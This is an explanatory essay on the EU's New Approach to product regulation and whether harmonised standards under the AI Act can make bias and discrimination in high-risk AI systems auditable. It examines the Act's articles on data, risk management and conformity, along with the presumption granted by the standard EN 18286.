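# Can harmonised standards make AI fairness auditable? The EU's New Approach and the AI Act

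## What is the New Approach, and what does it delegate?

The New Approach is how the European Union has regulated most industrial products since 1985. The law sets the results a product must achieve, and private European standards bodies write the technical details. A product made to the relevant standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. Laws of this type cover toys, lifts, machinery, medical devices and radio equipment.

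In 2024 the EU extended the New Approach to artificial intelligence through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act covers familiar hazards, such as a faulty safety component in a machine, as well as the risk that hiring or lending software discriminates against the people it assesses. An auditor can check for discrimination only after someone has decided what to measure and what result is acceptable, and the New Approach leaves much of that decision to the standards bodies. How well they can make it depends partly on their existing strengths.

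### The trade problem behind the 1985 resolution

Until 1985 the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, tried to open its internal market by writing product specifications into law. Member states had different safety rules for the same goods, so a manufacturer might have to redesign and retest a product for each country. The Community replaced these rules with directives, which are laws that each member state must put into its own legislation. The directives were very technical and often covered a single type of part, such as the rear-view mirrors of tractors. They took years to draft, and any one government could block them because Article 100 of the Community's founding treaty required unanimity.

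In March 1985, the British trade minister, Paul Channon, called progress on technical harmonisation "disappointingly slow" in Parliament (Hansard, 1985). In December, the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, partly explained the delay in a written answer, saying that common technical standards were "frequently held up by objections from one or two member states" (Hansard, 1985).

The Council (1985), the body in which national ministers adopt EU law, responded with its *Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach to technical harmonization and standards*. Directives would contain only essential requirements, the results a product must achieve for safety or another public interest. Standards bodies would write the specifications that manufacturers design and test against. Those specifications would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to a harmonised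 standard met the essential requirements. A manufacturer that used its own methods would have to prove that its product met them.

The resolution did not change the voting rule. Member states did that separately in the Single European Act, which allowed majority votes on most internal market laws from 1987. Thatcher made her remark in an answer about that change. Because shorter laws and easier votes arrived at nearly the same time, it is hard to say how much of the later speed came from delegation.

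Ministers meant to keep responsibility for safety while delegating the technical work. A member state could pull a dangerous product from sale even if its paperwork was in order. It then had to tell the Commission, the EU's executive, whether the cause was the product, the manufacturer's use of the standard, or a shortcoming in the standard. The Council also wanted essential requirements precise enough for a certification body to certify products against them directly, before any standard existed. This condition is demanding because the law should be clear enough that certifiers use standards only to save work, not to work out what it means.

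The resolution also sets conditions for using the method. It must be "genuinely possible to distinguish" essential requirements from manufacturing specifications. If protecting the public takes so many specifications that legislators would have to write them into the law anyway, little is left to delegate. The subject must also lend itself to standardisation, and the products must be similar enough to share one set of requirements. On these grounds, the Council ranked safety ahead of health as a field for the new method. The resolution does not mention discrimination, although the phrase "other requirements in the general interest" leaves room for aims beyond safety.

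The Community had tried something similar once before, for electrical equipment in 1973. The first directive under the resolution covered simple pressure vessels in 1987, and one on toys followed in 1988. According to *The 'New Approach'*, an explanatory page by the standards body CEN, the mechanism applies throughout the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

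### What the EU added in 2008 and 2012

Two decades of such directives left the EU with inconsistent definitions and uneven supervision across products. In 2008 it adopted the New Legislative Framework, which has two main parts. Regulation 765/2008 set common rules for market surveillance, the CE mark, and accreditation, in which a national body checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent. Decision 768/2008 is a template for product laws. It contains standard definitions, standard duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a set of procedures for conformity assessment, the step in which a producer shows that its product meets the requirements. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes these procedures as ranging from internal control, where the producer checks its own product, to full quality assurance with a third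 party involved. Legislators choose from them each time they write a product law. The AI Act follows the template closely.

Four years later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) set rules for the standards themselves. It defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted "on the basis of a request made by the Commission" to apply EU harmonisation legislation. The same text could therefore be an ordinary standard or a harmonised one, depending on whether the Commission asked for it. The Regulation sets out how the Commission makes a request and assesses the resulting standard, and how a member state or the European Parliament can object. It also obliges the standards organisations to "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small firms, consumer groups and social stakeholders, which is much weaker than giving them a vote. Under a 2022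 amendment, only representatives of national standards bodies can decide whether to accept a request or adopt a standard.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to repeal and replace this Regulation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, judges the current law broadly a success but lists several problems, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to fast-moving technology, particularly software. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Small-business groups were still lobbying over the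 text on 3 December 2026, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the 2012 rules govern the AI standards for now.

### One requirement, from the law to the shop

The Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a newer regulation will replace in 2030, contains an essential requirement that toys clearly intended for children under 36 months, and any parts that come off them, be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. The directive specifies this outcome but gives no measurement, so a manufacturer cannot tell from it how large a toy or part must be.

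The measurement is in a standard, EN 71-1, which covers the mechanical and physical properties of toys. A harmonised standard starts when the Commission asks one or more of three recognised European organisations to write it, specifying what it must cover and setting a deadline. The organisation has one month to say whether it accepts. CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, handles toys. CENELEC is its counterpart for electrical goods, and the two work jointly on AI. The third organisation, ETSI, handles telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

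A technical committee of experts sent by the national bodies then drafts the text. Bisconti and Galisai explain that these experts use a controlled vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Changing one verb can therefore turn a duty into advice. The committee also prepares Annex Z, which matches clauses of the standard to provisions of the law. Bisconti and Galisai stress that this matching has to be exact, because a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

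The committee can draw on existing global standards. Under an agreement between CEN and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), European bodies can adopt a global standard in full or refer to parts of it. This works only when the global standard has the same aims as the European law.

In the next stage, the enquiry, the national standards bodies circulate the draft in their own countries, collect comments and vote. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies usually vote again on the final text. If they approve it, each publishes it as a national standard and withdraws any older one that conflicts with it. A German toy maker therefore buys DIN EN 71-1 and a French one buys NF EN 71-1, which have the same content.

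At this point the text is a European standard with no special legal standing. The Commission now assesses whether it meets the original request and the legal requirements it aims to cover. For most products, outside consultants have done much of this checking, but for AI the Commission has decided to rely on its own staff. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission wrote that its officials attend the AI committee's meetings as observers and advise on the law. They do not draft the standards, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content, though it can refuse a standard. If the assessment is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This step, called citation, gives the standard its legal effect.

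The manufacturer then tests the toy, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration of conformity. It may do the whole assessment itself if it has followed cited standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise it must submit a sample to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Finally, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the toy. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the toy meets EU law, although shoppers often take it for a seal of approval. Public authorities do not usually examine the toy before it goes on sale.

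Public authorities intervene afterwards, through market surveillance. They can buy products, test them, demand the technical file and order a recall. It is less clear how much they catch. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) describes a coordinated check of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, in which more than four in ten lacked required details. That check covered only the information on web pages. To find out whether a toy's parts are big enough, inspectors have to buy the toy and test it in a laboratory.

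### Why small parts were easy to delegate

EN 71-1 turns the swallowing requirement into a test with a small metal cylinder, roughly the size of a small child's throat. The cylinder is 31.7 millimetres across on the inside and has a sloping floor, so its depth runs from 25.4 millimetres on one side to 57.1 on the other. The tester places the toy, or any loose part of it, in the cylinder without squashing it and tries it in every position. If it fits entirely inside in any of them, the toy fails. The tester also treats the toy much as a toddler would, dropping it, twisting it and pulling at its parts with a force the standard specifies, and tests any piece that comes away in the cylinder too.

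Manufacturers, consumer groups and governments on a toy committee all want to prevent choking, so they can debate exact measurements without debating the purpose of the rule. The United States uses a cylinder of the same dimensions but specifies it in a federal regulation. The EU's choice to leave the dimensions to a standard therefore probably had little effect on them, although it changed who wrote them.

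It also helps that size and strength are physical properties. They don't depend on where a teddy bear is used, so the manufacturer can check them before any child touches it. Two laboratories testing the same bear with the same gauge should get the same result. According to Bisconti and Galisai, standardisation in general requires stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results.

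The cylinder only approximates a child's throat. A ball slightly too wide to fit inside it can still block a child's airway, so EN 71-1 has a separate, wider gauge of 44.5 millimetres for small balls. A standards committee can fix this kind of error by adding another measurement, because accident reports show where the test fails and doctors can explain why.

The verdict also does not depend on who uses the toy. The laboratory checks whether a button eye fits in the cylinder, and needs to know nothing about the child's family, sex or country. The user matters only when someone decides whether a toy is "clearly intended" for children under three. This cannot be measured with a gauge, so authorities judge it from the toy's design and likely use. A manufacturer might prefer to avoid the test by printing an age warning on the box, but the directive forbids warnings that conflict with the intended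 use. The standard therefore applies only after people have judged who needs protecting. With toys that judgement is usually easy, and it comes down to a single age limit.

### How the AI Act uses the method

The AI Act places most of its product-style duties on two parties, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. When a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Deployers of high-risk AI must follow the instructions and monitor how the system performs. Toy law has no real counterpart to the deployer, since parents have no legal duty to do either with a toy.

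High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first consists of products that EU law already regulates and safety components of those products, as with software in a medical device. The second consists of systems for uses the Act lists as sensitive, including hiring, education, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and migration. Other parts of the Act ban a few practices, require some systems to be identified as AI, and regulate general-purpose models.

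For high-risk systems, the Act follows the New Approach almost step by step. It sets essential requirements, and the provider must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark, digitally where necessary. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, under internal control. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed these rules but kept the basic design.

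CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission made its first request for standards under the AI Act in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. The Commission's FAQ on AI standards lists ten areas for them to cover, including risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. None of the ten headings mentions fairness or discrimination, and the closest is the one on datasets.

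Existing international standards do not always fit the AI Act. The Commission cites ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

Unlike most earlier laws of this type, the AI Act aims to protect the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as health and safety. Standards for both purposes now go through the same process of request, draft, vote and citation that produced a gauge for teddy bears' eyes. A provider of hiring software can measure a lot before selling it, including how often it rejects women and men in a test dataset. But the provider cannot know who will apply for which jobs, or what each employer will do with the scores. Bisconti and Galisai, who broadly support AI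 standards, accept that a general standard can prescribe methods, records and types of test but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector.

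## What does the AI Act require of providers about bias and discrimination?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, reduce it, test the system and document what they did. These duties will apply to hiring and credit-scoring software from 2 December 2027. The Act does not name a fairness metric (a number that compares a system's results across groups of people) or set a maximum difference between groups.

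Most of the AI Act's requirements on bias and discrimination are in five articles: Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, Article 13 on instructions for deployers, Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, and Article 27 on fundamental rights impact assessments. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting them. Article 27 applies to certain deployers rather than to providers.

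Article 10 requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but the Act does not define discrimination. The definition comes from older laws, which apply to employers and banks whether or not they use AI.

### What EU law counts as discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. If a hiring tool deducts points because an applicant is a woman, and the employer rejects her based on the resulting score, that is direct discrimination. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) stresses that nobody needs to have intended it. A machine learning model can learn to penalise women from past hiring decisions without anyone choosing that. The employer usually cannot defend itself by showing that the tool saved money or predicted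 performance well. The law allows only narrow exceptions, such as for a job that genuinely requires a certain characteristic, and somewhat wider ones for age.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Suppose a bank's model gives lower scores to part-time workers. More women than men work part-time in the EU, so the model lowers women's scores more often, even if it never receives data on anyone's sex.

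The bank may still be acting lawfully if it has an objective justification, which requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. Predicting whether borrowers will repay is a legitimate aim. The bank would also have to show that part-time work helps to predict repayment even when the model already includes the applicant's income, and that it could not use a less harmful factor instead. An auditor can calculate the difference in scores between women and men, but deciding whether the bank's justification is sufficient requires a legal judgement about that particular bank and its alternatives.

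Meding adds intersectional discrimination, in which the disadvantage comes from a combination of characteristics. A hiring tool might give women and men similar scores overall, and older and younger applicants similar scores, yet give low scores to older women. Separate checks by sex and by age would miss this. Meding considers it an open question whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises intersectional discrimination as a distinct form.

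### Protection varies by ground and sector

EU equality directives protect people on six grounds, though not all six in every area of life: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy, Rizou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) lists four directives. One, from 2000, covers racial and ethnic origin in both work and services. Two cover sex, one at work and the other in access to goods and services. The fourth covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work.

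A job applicant can therefore rely on all six grounds, but a mortgage applicant can rely on only two. If a hiring tool rejects a 60-year-old because of her age, she has a claim under EU law unless the employer can justify the difference in treatment. If a bank refuses her a mortgage for the same reason, she has no claim under the four directives, though she might have one under national law. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which Meding leaves aside, bars lenders from discriminating on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026, and it does not cover mortgages or business loans.

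The Charter lists more grounds, including language, property, social origin and birth. Meding treats the list as closed, but Roy and colleagues treat it as open, and the Charter's wording, "any ground such as", supports them. However, the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Lawyers disagree about how far one private party can use it against another, such as a rejected applicant against a software company.

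Income and social class have even less protection. Roy and colleagues conclude that EU law does not protect socio-economic status as such, although a 2019 comparison found related grounds in the laws of ten member states, including economic vulnerability in France. Class is hard to separate from ethnicity in lending. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), warns that credit scoring can mask bias based on where clients live or on their ethnicity. A model that gives lower scores to people from a poor district may be lawful in one city but indirectly discriminate in another, where most residents of such a district belong to an ethnic minority.

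A single European standard for bias would therefore have to work with law that varies by product and sometimes by country. A toy standard did not have this problem, because the choking risk to children is the same in every member state.

### Risk management before and after sale

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify and assess known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them. It must also use what it learns after the product goes on sale. Meding points out that the first draft of this article did not mention fundamental rights, which the Council added in 2022. Non-discrimination is one of those rights, so a company selling software that ranks CVs has to consider whether it might treat women or disabled applicants worse.

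The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. For example, a provider can warn employers not to reject someone solely because of a ranking, but it can do little about a manager who follows the ranking only when it confirms a prejudice.

Some risk will remain, and the provider may sell the system only if this residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges. For most hiring and lending software, the provider assesses its own product, so in practice it also decides whether the risk is acceptable, unless an authority later disagrees.

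Article 9 also contains the Act's closest equivalent to the metal cylinder used to test toys. Before sale, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The legislators left both the metrics and the thresholds to be chosen later, but the provider must choose them before it tests. This makes it harder to try several metrics and report only the one that makes the system look fair, a practice Meding describes as "fairness hacking". The practice is possible because some metrics conflict mathematically, so a system that does badly on one may do well on another.

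A provider can still commit itself to a lenient threshold. Two providers could build identical tools, get identical test results, and reach opposite conclusions because one had decided to tolerate a bigger difference between men and women. Article 9 requires a procedure and some measurement, but the only result it requires is a level of risk that someone judges acceptable.

### Examining the data

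Article 10 contains the AI Act's most explicit duties on bias. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing datasets for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination, and must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. Both duties are procedural. A provider can breach them by failing to look for bias, and an auditor can check whether it looked, but the article does not specify how much bias may remain.

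Other parts of Article 10 require the data itself to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the system's geographical and practical setting where the intended purpose requires this. A vendor that trained a CV ranker on applications to Swedish engineering firms would need other data before selling it to Portuguese hospitals. An auditor could compare the share of older applicants in the dataset with their share among real applicants, but would still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

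Good data in this sense can also reproduce discrimination. Meding cites a distinction between biased training data, where the records are wrong or leave people out, and unequal ground truth, where they accurately describe an unequal world. If a firm promoted few women for twenty years, a model trained on its complete and error-free personnel files will learn that women rarely succeed there. Making the dataset more representative of the firm would not help.

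The Act does not define bias, which leaves a lot to be settled by a standard. Meding notes that researchers do not agree on a definition either, and that one classification has 21 categories. He thinks the legislators probably had a fairly technical idea in mind, concerning the diversity of the training data rather than social or structural causes.

Even with a definition, the provider has to make a difficult legal prediction about whether a pattern in its data is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination by customers it may not have met. For indirect discrimination, the answer partly depends on whether each customer has an objective justification. Meding adds that predicting the individual outputs of larger models is technically very hard, perhaps impossible.

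The duty to look for bias is arguably wider than the ban on discrimination, so the uneven coverage of equality law matters less here. Article 10 also covers biases with "a negative impact on fundamental rights". For example, a bias against older mortgage applicants may not lead to discrimination that the directives prohibit, but the Charter lists age as a prohibited ground of discrimination, so a cautious provider would examine age in lending data too.

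### What providers must report about results

Under Article 13, providers must give deployers instructions that state the system's level of accuracy, how they measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk. The instructions must also describe performance for specific people or groups, but only "when appropriate", and a provider could argue that a breakdown by group was not appropriate for its product. An employer might learn from such a breakdown that a CV ranker makes more mistakes about applicants with foreign degrees. Article 13 requires the provider to measure and disclose performance, but it does not stop the provider from selling the tool or the employer from buying it.

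The provider must also keep a technical file for the authorities. *Annex 4*, on the Commission's website, says the file must include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for specific groups. This time the accuracy requirement is not qualified by "when appropriate", so the authorities may be entitled to figures that the employer never sees. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) lets small and medium-sized firms, and some larger ones, supply this information in a simplified form.

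Accuracy for each group is useful but incomplete evidence of whether a tool discriminates. A tool can make equally few mistakes about men and women and still recommend far fewer women for interview. Whether the technical documentation shows this gap depends largely on which metrics the provider chooses to include.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in its instructions. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own earlier results. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool that is biased against a demographic group. The tool reduces that group's chances of getting jobs, and the bias can grow if developers then retrain the tool on its own results.

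Article 15's rule on feedback loops comes close to requiring a result, and it concerns outputs, but it applies only to systems that continue to learn. It would probably not apply if a vendor froze its model and released a newly trained version every year, although Article 10 would require the vendor to examine the new training data for the same problem.

### What some deployers must assess

The provider cannot know every setting in which customers will use its product. Article 27 partly fills this gap by requiring certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how, when and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, how it might harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. They must update the assessment when circumstances change and notify the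 market surveillance authority of the results.

The article applies this duty to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, which according to the European Commission's *Recital 96* can include education, healthcare, social services and housing. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. This is broader than Meding's description, which limits the duty to public bodies. A private bank that scores loan applicants, for example, must do an assessment. A public university that buys a tool to screen job applicants must also do one, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool does not have to.

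Article 27 requires the bank to carry out an assessment, but not to measure approval rates by group or to abandon a system that looks risky. The bank must take into account what the provider disclosed under Article 13, so if the provider left out performance by group, the bank starts with less evidence. Since the Omnibus, deployers can refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment they have already done under data protection law. This saves duplication, but a data protection assessment may contain little about whether a model ranks groups differently.

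### Using sensitive data to find bias

Testing whether a credit model disadvantages Roma applicants requires knowing or estimating which applicants are Roma. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations to process such "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a provider can usually test for bias on those grounds under the ordinary privacy rules.

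The AI Act contains an exception. In its original form, the subject of van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024), this was Article 10(5), and only providers of high-risk systems could use it. They could process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
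- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

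The Omnibus moved the rule from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep the same permission and six conditions. The main change is that deployers of high-risk systems can now use the exception too, as can providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A bank can therefore use data on its own customers to test a credit model it has bought. The European Union explains in the preamble that deployers can also cause harmful bias, and that bias can arise in systems that are not high-risk, such as tools for assessing applications for public permits.

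These additional users may use sensitive data only to address biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. The new article permits this use but expressly creates no duty to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that sensitive data still be used this way only when strictly necessary. The final text keeps that test for everyone.

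The move also lets providers use the exception earlier. Article 10 will not apply to hiring and lending systems until December 2027, but Article 4a is in Chapter I, which already applies, so providers have been able to use the exception since the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. They can collect evidence and correct their models before the duty to do so begins. The safeguards also remain part of Article 10. Its earlier wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance* reproduces, required datasets to meet the criteria in paragraphs 2 to 5. The new wording replaces the reference to paragraph 5 with one to Article 4a(1).

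The conditions protect people from misuse of their data, but they make outside checks harder. If no other party may access the data, a provider using the exception may be unable to share them with an independent auditor. Once the provider deletes the data, nobody can rerun the original test, and a later inspector may have only the provider's records and results to examine. The exception also gives nobody the power to make applicants disclose their ethnicity or religion, so many providers will still have incomplete data on the groups they most need to check.

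### Does the Act regulate data more than decisions?

Meding argues that the Act regulates what goes into an AI system more clearly than what comes out. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias in their datasets. Article 15 covers biased outputs, but only in feedback loops. Most research on algorithmic fairness measures outputs, such as how often a system recommends men and women. Bias can also come from design choices. For example, a vendor might train a CV ranker to predict how long people stay in a job. This could disadvantage women who leave after having children, even if the vendor checked its data carefully.

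He concludes that, because standards committees must stay within the law they are supporting, a standard cannot necessarily demand bias testing for outputs if the Act requires it only for inputs. The wording of Article 10 partly supports him. But the article covers testing data as well as training data, and testing data is used to check what a system produces. If a test set includes too few disabled applicants, the problem is that nobody can tell how the system treats them.

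Other articles deal with outputs more directly. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system itself, and it would be hard to assess the risk that a CV ranker discriminates without looking at its rankings. Article 13 covers performance for specific groups. Meding does not discuss that clause, which contains none of the terms he searched for in the Act ("discrimination", "fundamental right", "fairness" and "bias"). He quotes the requirement to document metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, but gives it little weight in his conclusion.

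Together, these provisions require providers to measure outputs and keep a record of them. Meding is right that, apart from the rule on feedback loops, the Act does not require providers to keep differences in outcomes below any particular level. A standards committee therefore has more room to require output tests than he suggests, but the legislators give it little guidance on what result should count as a failure.

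Meding suggests that the Act could be a *lex specialis* in relation to discrimination law, meaning a specific law that takes priority over general law on the points it covers. Equality law would then fill the gaps, including most questions about outputs. The risk is that a company might claim that following the Act's rules on data excuses it from equality law on the same point. The Act's preamble supports the opposite view, since it describes the Act as complementary to existing EU law on fundamental rights and employment.

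The two bodies of law also impose different duties on different parties. An employer who unlawfully disadvantages disabled applicants by using a vendor's tool is liable even if the vendor complied fully with the Act. A vendor that never examines its data breaches Article 10 whether or not any applicant suffers discrimination.

The Act may help equality law mainly by producing evidence, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how a tool scored other people. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation that providers must keep, if they need it for their work. The Omnibus routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and get the documents from the company if necessary. The public bodies can still ask a company directly if other laws give them that power. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence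 Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, includes sections on bias in performance measures and in data requirements.

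## What does the presumption of conformity prove, and what does it leave open?

Under the AI Act's presumption of conformity, if a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must accept that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption does not show that the system treats groups of people equally. It also does not protect a bank or an employer from a discrimination claim, because equality law has its own rules on proof.

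The first standard the Commission cited for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, concerns quality management. It does not cover the duties in Article 10 to examine data for bias and to reduce that bias.

### The conditions in Article 40

The presumption comes from Article 40(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. It applies to high-risk systems that conform to cited harmonised standards "or parts thereof", and only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

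A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only after its reference is cited in the Official Journal. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release of 23 July from the British standards body, described EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", but the standard did not yet do so. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the standard as in force from 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. BSI's description was also too broad, since a standard can give a presumption only for the parts of the Act it covers.

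The provider must also follow the standard. For most hiring and lending software, the provider judges for itself whether it has done so, at least until an authority investigates. It can also follow only part of a standard. If it uses the standard's method for finding bias in its data but its own method for correcting that bias, it can rely on the presumption for the first task but needs its own evidence for the second.

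A provider that follows every clause of a harmonised standard is presumed to meet only the requirements that the standard covers. Suppose a standard explained how to examine data for bias but not how to decide whether the data is representative. Article 10 requires both, so the provider would still have to show by other means that its data was representative.

The European Commission says the presumption moves the burden onto public authorities "to disprove conformity". The Commission's own common specifications would create a similar presumption with the same limit on coverage, but they would be harder to ignore than a standard, because the European Commission's *Article 41* requires a provider that does not follow them to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

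The Act also contains a data presumption that does not depend on any standard. Under Article 42(1), authorities must presume that a system meets Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting in which customers will use it. Since Article 10(4) requires the data to take account of that same setting, a provider has to prove nearly the whole requirement before it can rely on the presumption. The presumption does not cover the separate duty to look for bias.

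### Annex ZA and the first cited standard

A provider can see what a standard covers in its Annex ZA, a table for one particular law. A standard that supports a second law has another table in Annex ZB. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that harmonised standards for the AI Act will have such an annex.

In the usual CEN template, one column lists provisions of the law and the next lists the clauses that support them, with space for remarks. Only normative clauses, those that set requirements, count, so a provider gains no presumption from following a recommendation. The template also includes warnings that the presumption lasts only while the standard remains on the Official Journal's list and that other EU laws may apply to the same product. For hiring and lending software, these include the equality directives.

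EN 18286 is a standard for quality management systems, the written procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls its work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector and is one of a set of related standards. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that its drafters designed it to address Article 17 of the AI Act. That article requires providers to have procedures for areas including design control, testing, data management, risk management and reporting serious incidents, and to specify which managers and staff are responsible for each.

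The standard is therefore based on Article 17, not Article 10. The two articles overlap in practice because a company needs a procedure for managing data before it can examine the data for bias. An auditor using EN 18286 could ask whether a lender's software supplier has written such a procedure, who approves the results and what happens when a test fails. A supplier could do all this and still have very few borrowers with disabilities in its training data. The auditor might then find nothing wrong with the quality management system, but the supplier would still have to show that its data met Article 10. JTC 21 is drafting a separate standard on bias.

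### Does the presumption apply to quality management?

EN 18286 may not give a legal presumption of conformity even for Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) refers only to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3. On a literal reading, a provider that follows EN 18286 has good evidence of compliance with Article 17 but no presumption.

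A second mismatch is that Article 40(1) applies to AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas EN 18286 sets requirements for organisations. The EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation avoids both problems because it expressly extends its presumption to manufacturers' processes, including quality management. The AI Act's drafters could have copied that wording.

Official texts are inconsistent about whether the presumption of conformity covers quality management under Article 17. In the standardisation request of June 2025, the European Commission described Article 40 as giving a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, but it also asked for a standard on quality management. Article 41 likewise lets the Commission adopt common specifications for Section 2 but not for Article 17.

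Article 17 supports the wider reading. It allows financial institutions to meet most of its requirements by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, but also requires them to take account of "any harmonised standards referred to in Article 40". This would be odd if those standards had nothing to do with quality management. The Digital Omnibus on AI also supports this reading. It added a passage to Article 40(2) asking for standards that make it easier to comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The passage refers to a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in Sections 2 and 3.

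The legislators apparently assumed that the presumption could cover Section 3, but they did not change the wording of Article 40(1). The Commission seems to have assumed the same when it decided to cite EN 18286, since citation would otherwise achieve little. A court might agree, or it might hold that an assumption in one paragraph cannot extend the rule in another. The answer would matter most to a provider in a close dispute over its procedures. It would not affect Article 10, for which EN 18286 gives no presumption on either reading.

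### How a credit-scoring provider assesses itself

Suppose a software company sells banks a model that scores people applying for consumer loans. From 2 December 2027, the company must complete a conformity assessment before putting a new model on the market. Article 43(2) requires internal control for credit scoring, whether or not the provider follows a standard. Annex VI sets out this procedure in three parts.

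The company first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. EN 18286 gives it requirements to check its procedures against. The company may also pay a private certifier to audit those procedures, but Annex VI does not require it to, and a certificate would not replace the rest of the assessment.

Next, the company examines its technical documentation, including the evidence on fairness, to decide whether the model meets Articles 8 to 15. Suppose that, in a test on 20,000 past applications, the model would have approved 70% of the men and 62% of the women. The company must decide whether it has properly investigated the causes of that gap, whether it has taken appropriate measures, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. EN 18286 can require someone to make and record these decisions, but it does not determine what they should be.

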